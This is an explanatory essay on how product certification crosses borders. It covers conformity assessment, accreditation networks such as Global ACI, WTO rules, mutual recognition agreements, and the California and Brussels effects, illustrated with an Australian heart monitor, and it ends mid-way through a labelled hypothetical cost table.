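# How Certification Regimes Spread or Fragment Across Borders

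## What certification is and what recognition across borders requires

In certification, an independent body states in writing that a product, service, person or organisation meets a specified requirement. Makers of electrical goods, aircraft parts and organic food depend on it, and governments and private bodies have begun to extend it to artificial intelligence. A certificate saves buyers and regulators from doing the checking themselves, but only if they are willing to rely on it, and those in other countries often are not. The International Organization for Standardization's brochure *Delivering supply chain confidence* repeats an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that 80% of trade involves some testing, calibration, inspection or certification.

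### A heart monitor and its paperwork

Take a wireless heart monitor, a patch that a patient wears on the chest and that sends readings by radio to a nurse's screen. A company in Melbourne makes it, sells it in Australia, and now wants to sell it abroad. The authorities of an importing country might ask for:

- laboratory reports showing that the patch will not shock or burn the wearer, that its radio keeps to the permitted frequencies, and that it does not interfere with other equipment;
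- clinical evidence that the readings are accurate enough for a doctor to act on;
- a certificate, from a body the authorities trust, that the design meets the country's own rules for medical devices;
- proof that the factory controls its production, which may mean another certificate or a visit from inspectors;
- an entry in a national register, and a local company that answers for the device if something goes wrong.

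The details vary by country and by how dangerous a faulty device would be. Australia makes similar demands of imported devices. A device must usually be on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before anyone may import, supply or advertise it there, and a company that ignores this risks civil and criminal penalties (Conventus Law, 2021). MedDeviceGuide's *Australia TGA Medical Device Registration*, a commercial guide for exporters, also lists a local sponsor, clinical evidence and a conformity assessment as requirements, and warns manufacturers not to assume that EU or US approval will be enough.

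Some of these demands come from technical regulations, which are product requirements that a government makes mandatory. Others come from standards, which are published requirements or methods that nobody has to follow unless a law or a contract says so. A legal limit on the patch's radio power is a technical regulation. A published method for measuring how much current leaks into the wearer's skin is a standard. *Technical barriers to trade*, a page from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), notes that a standard may become a technical regulation if a legislature writes it into law. Most standards are never written into law. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), written for the OECD, reports that fewer than 4,000 of nearly 25,000 European standards had any link to EU regulation, while the rest covered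 matters such as bed sizes, so that mattresses fit.

Somebody then has to show that the monitor meets the requirements. The general name for this is conformity assessment, and it takes in testing, inspection, audit and certification. The vocabulary comes from ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard numbered ISO/IEC 17000, which sorts the work by who does it:

- First-party assessment is the Melbourne company checking its own monitor. It remains first-party if the company hires a consultant to do the checking under its control. The written result is a supplier's declaration of conformity.
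- Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital chain that audits its suppliers. ISO puts regulators here too, when they act to protect consumers and the public.
- Third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest either. Certification is the written statement that results.

ISO has no word for the statement that a second party issues. In its vocabulary, a government inspector who passes a factory has not certified it. In practice, regulators do issue documents that they call certificates, and Australia's certificate affects the monitor's prospects in Britain.

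A certifier works under a certification scheme, which sets out what the certifier assesses, the requirements it applies and the method it uses. The scheme's owner may be a government, a trade association or the certifier itself, and a scheme is private if its owner is not a government. The certifier may keep checking a product after first certifying it, and may suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product stops meeting the requirements. A certificate provides assurance but is not, by itself, a legal guarantee.

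A product certificate confirms that a specific model and design of the monitor meets set requirements. A management-system certificate confirms that the company has procedures for controlling designs, vetting suppliers and handling complaints, and that it follows them. For medical devices, the usual management-system standard is ISO 13485. A company could hold a valid ISO 13485 certificate and still sell a patch that misses irregular heartbeats, because the auditor looked at how the company works and did not test the patch. An importing authority that accepts the certificate can therefore skip some or all of a factory visit, but it still needs other evidence that the patch's readings are accurate.

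### Who checks the checkers

ISO publishes standards but issues no certificates. Outside companies do the certifying, and they compete for the business. Many people think ISO certifies companies because its initials appear in certified companies' advertisements worldwide. ISO forbids anyone to use its logo in connection with certification.

Anyone can set up as a certifier, so a foreign regulator will want to know whether a laboratory or certifier in Melbourne is competent. Regulators usually rely on accreditation, in which an accreditation body examines the laboratory or certifier and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular line of work. The accreditation body's authority may come from a government, but ISO also allows for authority that comes from contracts, scheme owners or acceptance in the market. Accreditation is not compulsory everywhere, and ISO cautions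 that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Accreditation bodies in different countries accept each other's work through a worldwide arrangement, which a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has taken over from two older ones.

All these bodies follow a common set of rules written by ISO's Committee on Conformity Assessment (CASCO), set up in 1970. CASCO has 83 published standards, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *ISO/CASCO*. Five of them matter most here.

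| Standard | Who uses it | Its place in the monitor's paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17000 | Everyone | Defines the terms |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Electrical and radio test reports |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Certificate for the monitor |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Certificate for the company's quality system |
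| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Accreditation of the laboratory and the certifiers |

A regulator in London who has never heard of the Melbourne laboratory can still find out which rules it follows and who checked that it follows them. That gives the regulator a reason to trust the laboratory, but no duty to accept its results. CASCO is now extending this approach to AI through a joint working group on conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, which it runs with the international standards committee on AI.

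### The ladder of recognition

Without recognition, the Melbourne company must repeat the certification process in each new market, sending samples to a local laboratory, paying a local certifier and waiting. Governments can spare it some of this, and how much depends on what they agree to recognise. Correia de Brito and colleagues describe a wide spectrum of possibilities, which can be simplified fairly well into four levels of recognition.

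At the lowest level of recognition, the importing country accepts foreign test results but keeps the rest of its certification process. A local certifier still decides whether the monitor may carry a certificate, but it uses the Melbourne laboratory's report instead of ordering a new test. This only works if the laboratory measured what the importing country requires, so shared test standards are valuable even between countries whose laws differ. The International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's sister organisation, has such a scheme for electrical goods, called the IECEE-CB scheme. When Correia de Brito and colleagues described it, the scheme had 57 participating members, and a participating body in one country could use test reports from those in all the others. The monitor's electrical safety report could be accepted abroad in this way.

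At the next level of recognition, the importing country accepts a foreign body's certificate if that body assessed the product against the importing country's rules. Governments arrange this through a mutual recognition agreement (MRA). Britain and Australia have one that covers medical devices. The UK government's *Therapeutic Goods Administration Medical Devices Scope* lists the Australian regulator as an approved body under British law and provides for Britain to recognise the certificates that the regulator issues to Australian manufacturers. The Melbourne company therefore no longer needs an assessment by a certifier in Britain. Its patch must still meet British rules, and where those differ from Australian ones the company may have to alter the design or make two versions. A Korean firm holding a certificate from the same regulator could not count on the same treatment, because the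 provision refers to Australian manufacturers. Some MRAs restrict recognition by the origin of the goods in this way, but many do not.

An MRA therefore removes only some of the costs of exporting. Correia de Brito and colleagues count double testing, the risk that a foreign assessor will reject the product over a small difference in method, and delay. They think most of the cost comes from differences between the rules themselves, which an ordinary MRA doesn't change. The EU has tried to address this with some of its neighbours through "enhanced" agreements, under which the neighbour first brings its rules into line with the EU's.

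On the third rung, the importing country decides that the exporting country's rules for a product achieve the same level of protection as its own, even though the texts differ. If Britain treated Australia's rules for heart monitors as equivalent, the company could build the patch to Australian requirements, have it assessed against those, and ship it to Britain without a redesign or an assessment against British rules. The importing country makes this decision and may do so one product at a time, without requiring the exporting country to recognise its rules in return.

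Mutual recognition of rules is the highest level of recognition. A company that may lawfully sell a product in one country may also sell it in the other, and any exception needs a special justification. Correia de Brito and colleagues count only two such arrangements for goods in the world: the EU's internal market and the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. MBIE's *Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement on goods*, a guide from New Zealand's business ministry, states that any goods legal to sell in Australia are legal to sell in New Zealand, whatever New Zealand's own requirements for sale. Such goods therefore need none of the tests, certificates or registrations that New Zealand would otherwise demand as a condition of sale.

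The mutual recognition arrangement between Australia and New Zealand covers ordinary products such as toasters, but it has exceptions. The Australian statute behind it (Australian Government, 2025) leaves out customs, tax and intellectual property law, permanently exempts laws on quarantine and endangered species, and allows temporary and special exemptions. Clinica's *Australia and New Zealand to harmonise device regulation*, a trade-press report from soon after the signing, noted that therapeutic products had a special exemption while the two governments worked on a joint system of regulation. The EU does not rely on recognition of differing national rules for medical devices either. Its members first agreed on common safety objectives, and a riskier device needs a certificate from a notified body, an assessor that an EU state has designated for the purpose. Even close partners with long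 experience of trusting each other hesitated to accept each other's rules for products whose failure could kill someone.

An importing country can avoid the need to recognise foreign certificates by accepting a supplier's declaration of conformity. The company itself declares that its product meets the requirements and keeps a technical file in case the authorities ask for it. Much EU product law works this way for lower-risk goods. The approach suits products whose faults are easy to find and fix after sale, which probably excludes heart monitors.

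### What the WTO agreement requires

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* binds all WTO members and limits their choices on standards and conformity assessment. It covers products but not services, and a separate agreement covers specifications for governments' own purchases. Its strictest requirements concern standards. A government that writes a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard as a basis, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. If a regulation serves one of the aims named in the agreement and follows the international standard, other members must presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, until someone shows otherwise. A similar duty applies to international guides on conformity assessment, including CASCO's, but the agreement lists more reasons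 for departing from them, including national security.

The wording on foreign assessments is softer. Members must accept the results of other members' procedures "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that those procedures give the same assurance as their own. The importing government decides whether that condition is met. It must consider accreditation as a sign of a foreign laboratory's competence, but it may accept results only from bodies that the exporting government has designated. The obligations are weaker still for deeper forms of recognition. The agreement only encourages members to negotiate MRAs and to let foreign assessment bodies take part in their procedures. Members must give "positive consideration" to treating foreign rules as equivalent, but they have no general obligation to accept goods made to those rules.

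A government writing radio limits for the monitor therefore has to start from the international standard if there is a suitable one, but it can reject the Melbourne laboratory's report by explaining why it is not satisfied. The WTO committee that oversees the agreement has tried to help with guidelines on conformity assessment, which leave the treaty's wording unchanged. ANAB's *WTO TBT Committee Adopts New Guidelines to Support Conformity Assessment* (2024), a notice from an American accreditation body, welcomed them as a set of best practices. According to ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*, they point regulators towards accreditation and the arrangements between accreditation bodies. ILAC's enthusiasm is unsurprising, since it was one of the two organisations then running those arrangements.

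### When the standard spreads and the certificate does not

The United States has adopted an international standard without accepting certification to it in place of its own inspections. On 2 February 2026, a new US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) quality rule for medical devices took effect, writing ISO 13485 into American law by reference. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) presents the change as a way of harmonising American requirements with those of other regulators. If the Melbourne company already runs its factory to ISO 13485, it should find much of the American rule familiar. But the FDA still sends inspectors, and it began using a revised inspection process of its own on the same day. IntuitionLabs' *FDA QMSR ISO 13485 Inspection Playbook*, a vendor's guide to the change, states that an ISO certificate does not replace an FDA inspection.

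Britain's agreement with Australia works the other way round. Britain accepts the Australian regulator's certificate, but that certificate attests to compliance with British rules, so Australia's rules have not spread. A shared standard saves a company from redesigning its product, while an accepted certificate saves it from a second assessment. If Correia de Brito and colleagues are right that differing rules cause most of the cost, a shared standard may often be worth more, although they admit that little is known about how much companies save through MRAs.

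There are three predictions about what happens when certification crosses a border. The first is that accreditation networks carry certificates everywhere, because their members vouch for each other's competence, which makes a certificate from any of them credible to all. The second is that large markets export their rules, because companies build to the strictest requirement they can't ignore and other governments copy it. The third is that certification splits along national and commercial lines, as governments keep assessment with bodies they control and private schemes compete for customers. The first prediction is mainly about certificates and the second mainly about rules, so both could be true of the same heart monitor. Both certificates and rules could also fragment. A count of the countries that have adopted ISO 13485 would be good evidence that the standard has spread, but it wouldn't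 show whether any of those countries would accept the Melbourne certificate.

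## The case that accreditation networks spread certificates

Accreditation bodies sum up their aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". ILAC (2022), in its arrangement for laboratories, presents this as a goal of free trade. European Accreditation, in *Global ACI Recognition*, calls Europe's arrangement "an international passport to trade", which means products don't have to be tested and certified again in each importing country.

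They argue that accreditation spares buyers from having to check foreign certifiers themselves. Suppose a Munich hospital is considering the Melbourne heart monitor and receives the company's ISO 13485 certificate. The hospital can't send someone to Australia to check whether the certifier did a proper audit, and the German government can't inspect every certifier in the world. But an Australian accreditation body has already inspected this one. If accreditation bodies also inspect each other against a common standard, the hospital only has to trust the German body, which can vouch for its Australian counterpart. The worldwide arrangement had 126 accreditation bodies as full members in January 2026. Recognising each other in pairs would require 7,875 separate agreements, whereas under a single arrangement each body joins once. No legislature has to change a law, and the exporter pays for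 only one assessment.

### From a factory audit to a worldwide arrangement

The chain begins with the certifier, whose auditors visit the Melbourne company, read its procedures, interview staff and review the complaint files. The Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand (JAS-ANZ) checks the certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1, partly by watching its auditors at work. A different Australian body, NATA, would accredit the laboratory that tests the patch.

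JAS-ANZ then undergoes peer evaluation by staff from other accreditation bodies. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC) organises these evaluations in the region. APAC (2026) requires a newcomer to have operated for at least three years, taken applicants through a full cycle of accreditation with its own staff, and accredited at least two organisations in each field for which it wants recognition. Other members provide the evaluators free of charge, and the body under evaluation pays for their travel.

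IAF and ILAC's *IAF/ILAC Multilateral Mutual Recognition Arrangements (Arrangements)* (2025) sets out the common rules for these visits, and its latest version becomes mandatory in March 2027. The visit should preferably fit into one week. Evaluators read files, check whether the accreditation body chose suitable assessors for particular jobs, and watch it assess laboratories and certifiers. They normally watch an assessment in every field, but if the risk seems low they may skip up to half of the fields, as long as they cover all of them over two successive evaluations. A separate reviewer or panel goes through the report, and a group that excludes both the evaluators and the body's own staff makes the decision. The process repeats every four years with a mostly new team.

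Finally, outside evaluators examine how well each of the six recognised regional groups runs its own evaluations. The groups cover Europe, the Americas, Asia-Pacific, the Arab countries, Africa and southern Africa. Because of these checks, Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, can rely on the judgement of the Asia-Pacific group, APAC, about JAS-ANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, without sending anyone to Australia.

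At each level, people mostly check how the level below does its checking. Under the 2025 rules, peer evaluators watching JAS-ANZ assess a certifier need to watch only the part that takes place in the certifier's office, and need not follow the certifier's auditors into a factory. This keeps a worldwide system affordable, but the hospital's confidence depends on a small sample of observed assessments, probably none of them involving the Melbourne company.

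### One arrangement in place of two

Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the worldwide arrangement for bodies that accredit certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the one for bodies that accredit laboratories and inspectors. Many accreditation bodies belonged to both. In 2019 the two organisations agreed to form a single one, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, took over their work on 1 January 2026. Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) promised less duplication and said the regional groups would stay in charge of peer evaluation. By mid-April most former members had transferred, according to Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation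 Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators. IAF and ILAC no longer operate but still exist in law, partly to protect their trademarks.

The new arrangement is officially called the Multilateral Recognition Arrangement. It shares its initials with the MRAs that governments sign, but it is an agreement among accreditation bodies.

Trademarks have complicated the merger. Global ACI has a new mark for accredited certificates and planned to introduce it in each country once it was registered there. Members meeting in Prague in April 2026 concluded that a staggered introduction could confuse people and affect competition among certifiers, so they paused the plan, according to *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) from UKAS, Britain's accreditation body. They put off the decision until October. The old marks remain valid, and Global ACI expects them to last until at least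 January 2029.

Global ACI began the year with 126 full members, 14 associates and 49 stakeholder organisations. Certifiers and laboratories can't join directly. The American body ANAB has signed the arrangement and, according to its *International Recognition*, the regional ones for the Americas and Asia-Pacific. European signatories include the British and Czech bodies. HKAS's *Multilateral/Mutual Recognition Arrangements (MRA)* confirms that Hong Kong's body has signed too. Mainland China's accreditation service, CNAS, is on ILAC's list of signatories to the old laboratory arrangement, and Global ACI has promised to keep recognising accreditations granted under it.

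Accreditation bodies sign recognition arrangements for specific kinds of work, of which there are eleven. Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026) lists the Czech body for all of them except biobanks, with dates going back to 1999. ILAC's list includes Cambodia only for testing. Management-system certification is further divided by standard, and the schemes APAC (2026) lists already include AI management systems.

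The subdivisions affect how useful a certificate is abroad. IAF called certificates "equivalent" if they were based on the same endorsed standard, as two ISO 13485 certificates are. If only the rules for the certifiers were the same, it called the certificates "equally reliable". Product certificates issued against Australian and British requirements might be equally reliable but certify different things.

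### What signatories promise and how they lose their place

Under ILAC's text, each signatory treats an accreditation by any other signatory as equivalent to its own. It accepts the resulting certificates and reports "for its own purposes", on the same terms as those from bodies it has accredited. It also has to investigate complaints from other signatories, supply evaluators, and promote acceptance among users in its own country. Global ACI (2026) describes the new arrangement similarly, as an agreement among signatories to treat each other's accreditation programmes and competence as equivalent. A body that signs commits to follow the terms "to the best of our ability". DAkkS is therefore committed to treating the Australian certificate equally, but the Munich hospital can reject it for any reason.

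A signatory can lose its place for failing to fix problems in time, a critical failure to meet the rules, a substantiated complaint, or organisational changes that its peers can't accept. The first sanction is usually suspension, which lasts six months at most and may cover all of its work or only some fields. A suspended body may have to stop putting the arrangement's mark on accreditation documents and tell every certifier and laboratory it has accredited about the suspension. It can appeal, but if its peers expel it, it has to reapply as a newcomer.

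Accreditation bodies have similar powers over certifiers, and Ireland's used them in 2023 to suspend the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), a state body. According to Oireachtas (2023), an Irish parliamentary record, an audit in June found several failures to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, and the suspension lasted until 1 September. NSAI could keep auditing to ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 if it met certain conditions. ANAB's public record for management-system certifiers gives "voluntary" as the reason for every suspension in 2024 and 2025, so those suspensions are weaker evidence that accreditation bodies enforce their standards.

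It is harder to judge how strict accreditation bodies are with each other, because their evaluation reports are confidential. A body may ask for its own report to be shared with a named outsider, but it must give reasons, and a committee then decides whether to allow it.

### How ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 spread

The strongest argument for the system is the number of certificates in circulation. ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO 14001, for environmental management, are the most popular standards of this kind. IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) explains that the annual ISO Survey counts only certificates from accredited certifiers. The ISO 9001 figures below come from *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary by the certifier Global STD.

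| Selected countries | ISO 9001 certificates, 2024 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 651,851 | 44% |
| India | 95,007 | 6% |
| Germany | 45,983 | 3% |
| Japan | 41,525 | 3% |
| United States | 28,783 | 2% |
| World | 1,474,118 | 100% |

China's share of ISO 14001 certificates is larger still, at 381,019 out of 676,232.

The 76% rise in ISO 9001 certificates between 2023 and 2024 is probably almost all an artefact of missing data. Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number* reports that the 2023 count of 837,978 left out China. Without China, the 2024 total is about 822,000, slightly less than the year before, and ISO 14001 shows the same pattern. Germany's 2024 count may be too low. Global STD credits the 2024 numbers to CertSearch, an IAF database to which certifiers were supposed to upload their certificates, but Germany's accreditation body doesn't enforce that rule.

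In *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (2002), Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson studied ISO 9000 certificates (the family that includes ISO 9001) in 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. They wanted to know whether companies got certified because customers pressed them to or because they were copying rivals. If pressure from customers matters, certificates should spread between countries that trade heavily with each other. If companies copy their rivals, certificates should also spread between countries that hold similar positions in world trade, even if they trade little with each other. The data supported both explanations, and governments and foreign multinationals also seemed to encourage adoption.

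Charles Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, looked at individual firms instead of national totals. Corbett tested whether European companies adopted the standard first and asked their suppliers abroad to do the same, and whether it then spread to other firms in the suppliers' countries. More than 5,000 firms in nine countries were surveyed about when and why they sought certification, and their answers were consistent with that sequence. Firms' accounts of their own motives are not the strongest evidence, but the dates they gave also support this explanation.

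ISO 14001 seems to have spread in much the same way. *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006), by Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged adoption in countries whose main export markets had adopted the standard. In *Information Asymmetries as Trade Barriers* (2009), Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 9000 certification was associated with higher exports, especially for developing countries. Defenders of accreditation would predict roughly this result, since buyers know least about suppliers in distant countries with weak institutions.

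Trade explains only part of the spread. The consultancy Mesopartner compared the 2019 survey with export figures and found that Italy, India and Spain had many more certified companies than countries with similar exports. The studies show certificates spreading along trade routes, often because a customer asked for one, but they can't isolate the effect of accreditation because they don't compare accredited certificates with unaccredited ones. A powerful buyer might have got much the same result by naming a few certifiers it trusted. The accreditation network probably helped the spread rather than caused it, by making it easier for suppliers everywhere to find an acceptable certifier nearby.

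### Governments, fees and forgeries

The arrangement does not bind governments. Under ILAC's text, it creates no obligations with "binding effect in domestic or international law". Its defenders can reply that it was never meant to, and that governments may adopt it whenever they like. Global ACI offers regulators a model clause that requires certificates to come from bodies accredited by one of its signatories. Correia de Brito and colleagues also thought that voluntary networks of this kind were attractive to regulators because they work to international standards. But governments can just as easily add their own requirements. In mainland China, certifiers must follow local regulations as well as the accreditation rules. DQS's *Impact to Clients from QMS Certification Rules in China* (2025), a certifier's briefing, describes revised government rules for ISO 9001 certification that took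 effect on the day Global ACI opened. This evidence does not show how often regulators accept foreign certificates in practice.

A second worry is that the company chooses and pays its certifier, and can switch to another next time. The most persuasive evidence that this matters comes from pollution auditing. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant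 complied, and the plants went on to cut their pollution.

Defenders of accreditation would answer that it supplies the missing check, since a lax certifier risks losing its accreditation. On the evidence, this is only partly right. Accreditation does give certifiers more to lose if they are caught, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor, and accreditation assessors mostly review how a certifier works instead of repeating its audits.

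Some certificates come from certifiers that no recognised body has accredited, and others are forged. A web page of unclear authorship, IAF (2024), estimates that the team behind CertSearch detects 20,000 fakes a year. That number deserves caution, but the database is a sensible remedy because a buyer can look up a certificate to see whether it is real. This works only if the database is complete, and the same page put its coverage at roughly half of 2.4 million certificates. IAF made uploads mandatory for accredited management-system certifiers, as UKAS's *Activation of CertSearch Account* (2024) reminded its customers. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, is a major member of the network and openly refuses to apply the rule. Its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* states that DAkkS disregards the requirement when it assesses certifiers, and warns that even voluntary uploads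 may break accreditation law because the data would leave the country's legal area. A buyer who can't find a German certificate in CertSearch therefore can't conclude that it is fake.

### Certificates without changed practice

Even a genuine, accredited certificate may be weak evidence of how an organisation operates day to day. Olivier Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found a good deal of paperwork and procedure that served mainly to satisfy the auditor. Researchers call this symbolic certification, or decoupling. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared certified facilities and found better environmental performance at those that had implemented ISO 14001 properly than at those that had implemented it poorly.

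Other research is more favorable to certification. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 reduced the time they spent in breach of pollution law, after correcting for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel found that Californian firms with ISO 9001 survived longer and grew faster than similar firms without it. EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) reports a preliminary finding by the Standards Council of Canada that, at the national level, a 1% rise in ISO 14001 certificates is associated with a 0.14% fall in emissions per unit of GDP. The council accredits certifiers, so it has an interest in the result, and a correlation between countries can't show that the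 certificates caused the fall.

These findings can all be true. Certification may improve the average firm a little while many firms do the minimum. But a foreign buyer cannot use the certificate to distinguish firms that apply the standard carefully from those that adopt it for show, because both hold the same certificate and the accreditation network helps both gain recognition abroad.

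## The case that large markets spread their own rules

Accreditation can make a foreign certificate credible, but it doesn't reduce the differences between countries' rules. Some scholars think those differences shrink even without a treaty, because companies find it cheaper to build everything to the rules of the largest strict market. In *Trading up*, the political scientist David Vogel (1995) called this the California effect. The best-known example is California's limits on car exhaust.

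### California's exhaust rules

California regulated exhaust before the federal government did. A 1959 state law ordered officials to determine how much exhaust pollution was compatible with public health, and during the 1960s the state issued the country's first vehicle emissions standards. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own limits for new vehicles, which spared carmakers from having to meet different rules in different states. Federal law also stops states from requiring their own certification or inspection of emissions before a new car's first sale. Only California can ask for a waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant one unless certain disqualifying conditions apply.

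Congress accepted that California's circumstances were unusual enough to justify stricter limits, and some members also wanted to use the state to test standards. According to *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*, the only remark about the waiver during the debate came from a Californian, who predicted that the state would "act as a testing agent" for the whole country.

Congress later let other states adopt California's limits, but not write their own. By 2025 California had received more than 100 waivers, and 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of its vehicle standards. California estimates that it and these states accounted for more than 40% of new cars and other light vehicles registered in the United States in 2023.

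Other states could easily copy California's rules because California had already done the research and carmakers already had models that complied. The Californian market was too big for carmakers to give up, and building one model for the whole country could cost less than building two. Each state that adopted the rules made a separate, dirtier model less worthwhile. Vogel told Ma and Woods (2022), in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*, that car emissions were the prime example of the effect, and also mentioned energy-saving appliances, building codes and labels on hazardous materials.

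In the 1980s, Germany similarly pressed the European Community to tighten its exhaust limits. Germans were worried about acid rain, but their carmakers also exported heavily to the United States and already built cars to stricter American limits. Tighter European rules would cost these carmakers less than they would cost some of their rivals.

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, looked for the same pattern in developing countries. If Vogel is right, how much a country trades overall should matter less than whether it exports to strict markets. Countries that exported more cars and car parts to places with strict exhaust limits tended to have stricter limits themselves, as did countries with more foreign investment in their car industries. Earlier studies had produced mixed results, but most had counted trade with strict and lax countries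 together. The new result is a correlation, and it can't show that exporters lobbied for the rules, as Vogel's account would predict.

California's influence on other states looks much weaker for pollution in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, compared what states' pollution controls cost between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. This is weaker evidence against Vogel's theory than it might seem, because a carmaker has to change its cars to sell them in California, but a steelworks in Ohio can sell steel there without cutting its pollution.

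California's power to set its own limits is now in doubt. In June 2025 President Trump signed three congressional resolutions that rescinded recent waivers, and 11 states sued the same day, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). California lost its authority to ban new petrol cars after 2035. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from the state's rules, so companies do not always adopt a strict market's rules everywhere.

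In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers for possible repeal by a simple majority. Its reasoning was close to Vogel's theory, as it said the waivers had "prospective, national effects", since other states adopt them too. A federal judge blocked the move in September (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The administration appealed, and in November senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). The lawsuit over the 2025 repeal is also unresolved.

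### Bradford's five conditions

California needs federal permission to set its limits, whereas the EU makes law for its own market. Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that this lets the EU set rules for much of the world's business without negotiating with anyone, and developed the argument in a 2020 book of the same name. Market size alone can't explain it, since the United States, China and Japan have large markets too. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions that must all hold:

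- **Market size.** Leaving the market must cost foreign companies more than adapting to it. EU rules on recycling cars and limiting toxic metals in them had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but did affect Japanese and Korean ones.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs expert staff and the power to punish companies, above all by keeping their goods off the market.
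- **Strict rules.** Companies that build to the strictest rule can ignore laxer ones. On consumer and environmental protection, the United States was usually stricter until the 1980s and the EU has usually been stricter since.
- **Targets that cannot move away.** A company can move its headquarters to escape a tax, but it can't move Europe's consumers. Some later writers give this condition a different meaning, that customers keep buying even if compliance raises the price.
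- **Production that is costly to split.** Making one version for Europe and another for everyone else must be impossible or not worth the money.

The last condition matters most for certification, because without it companies would follow EU rules only for the EU market. Sometimes the obstacle to doing this is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, American approval could not save the deal, because two companies can't merge in only one country. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when a company can't easily separate Europeans' data from everyone else's. More often it is cost. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the products. Some American farmers grow only genetically modified crops that the EU has approved, because separate fields, equipment and storage would cost too much.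 Bradford (2021) points out in *The European Union in a globalised world* that a company may also keep one version for the sake of its brand, since customers elsewhere may resent getting less protection than Europeans.

Bradford distinguishes between companies following EU rules outside the EU and foreign governments adopting those rules. If the Melbourne company redesigns its heart monitor for the EU and then sells the same model in Chile, where no law requires the changes, that is the de facto Brussels effect. If Chile later writes the EU's requirements into its own law, that is the de jure effect. Companies that already comply may lobby for such a law because it imposes the same costs on their local competitors. Even without lobbying, governments may copy the EU's rules because they are detailed and available in many languages, which helps countries with few regulators.

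Some EU laws apply abroad directly, which is different from either effect. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers developers outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, as Almada (2025) explains in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* A Melbourne developer whose software analyses readings for a Munich hospital may have to comply for that reason alone. The de facto effect begins only if the developer also follows the EU's rules for customers the law doesn't cover.

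### One version or two

Whether a company makes one version or two is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose it has decided to sell in the EU and has designed a product that complies. It can sell that product everywhere, or develop a cheaper one for its other markets. Let *F* be the fixed cost of the second version, including design, testing and separate stock. Let *c* be the extra cost of making each unit to EU rules, and *Q* the number of units the company expects to sell outside the EU. One version pays if:

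*F* > *c* × *Q*

All the figures below, and the EU rules behind them, are invented.

| | Heart monitor | Hospital alert software |
|---|---|---|
| EU requirement | A tougher waterproof seal | A stored record of every alert |
| Extra cost per unit (*c*) | €4 per patch | €6 per patient |
| Sales outside the EU (*Q*) | 100,000 patches | 200,000 patients |
| Extra cost of one version (*c* × *Q*) | €400,000 | €1,200,000 |
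| Fixed cost of a second version (*F*) | €900,000 | €50,000 |
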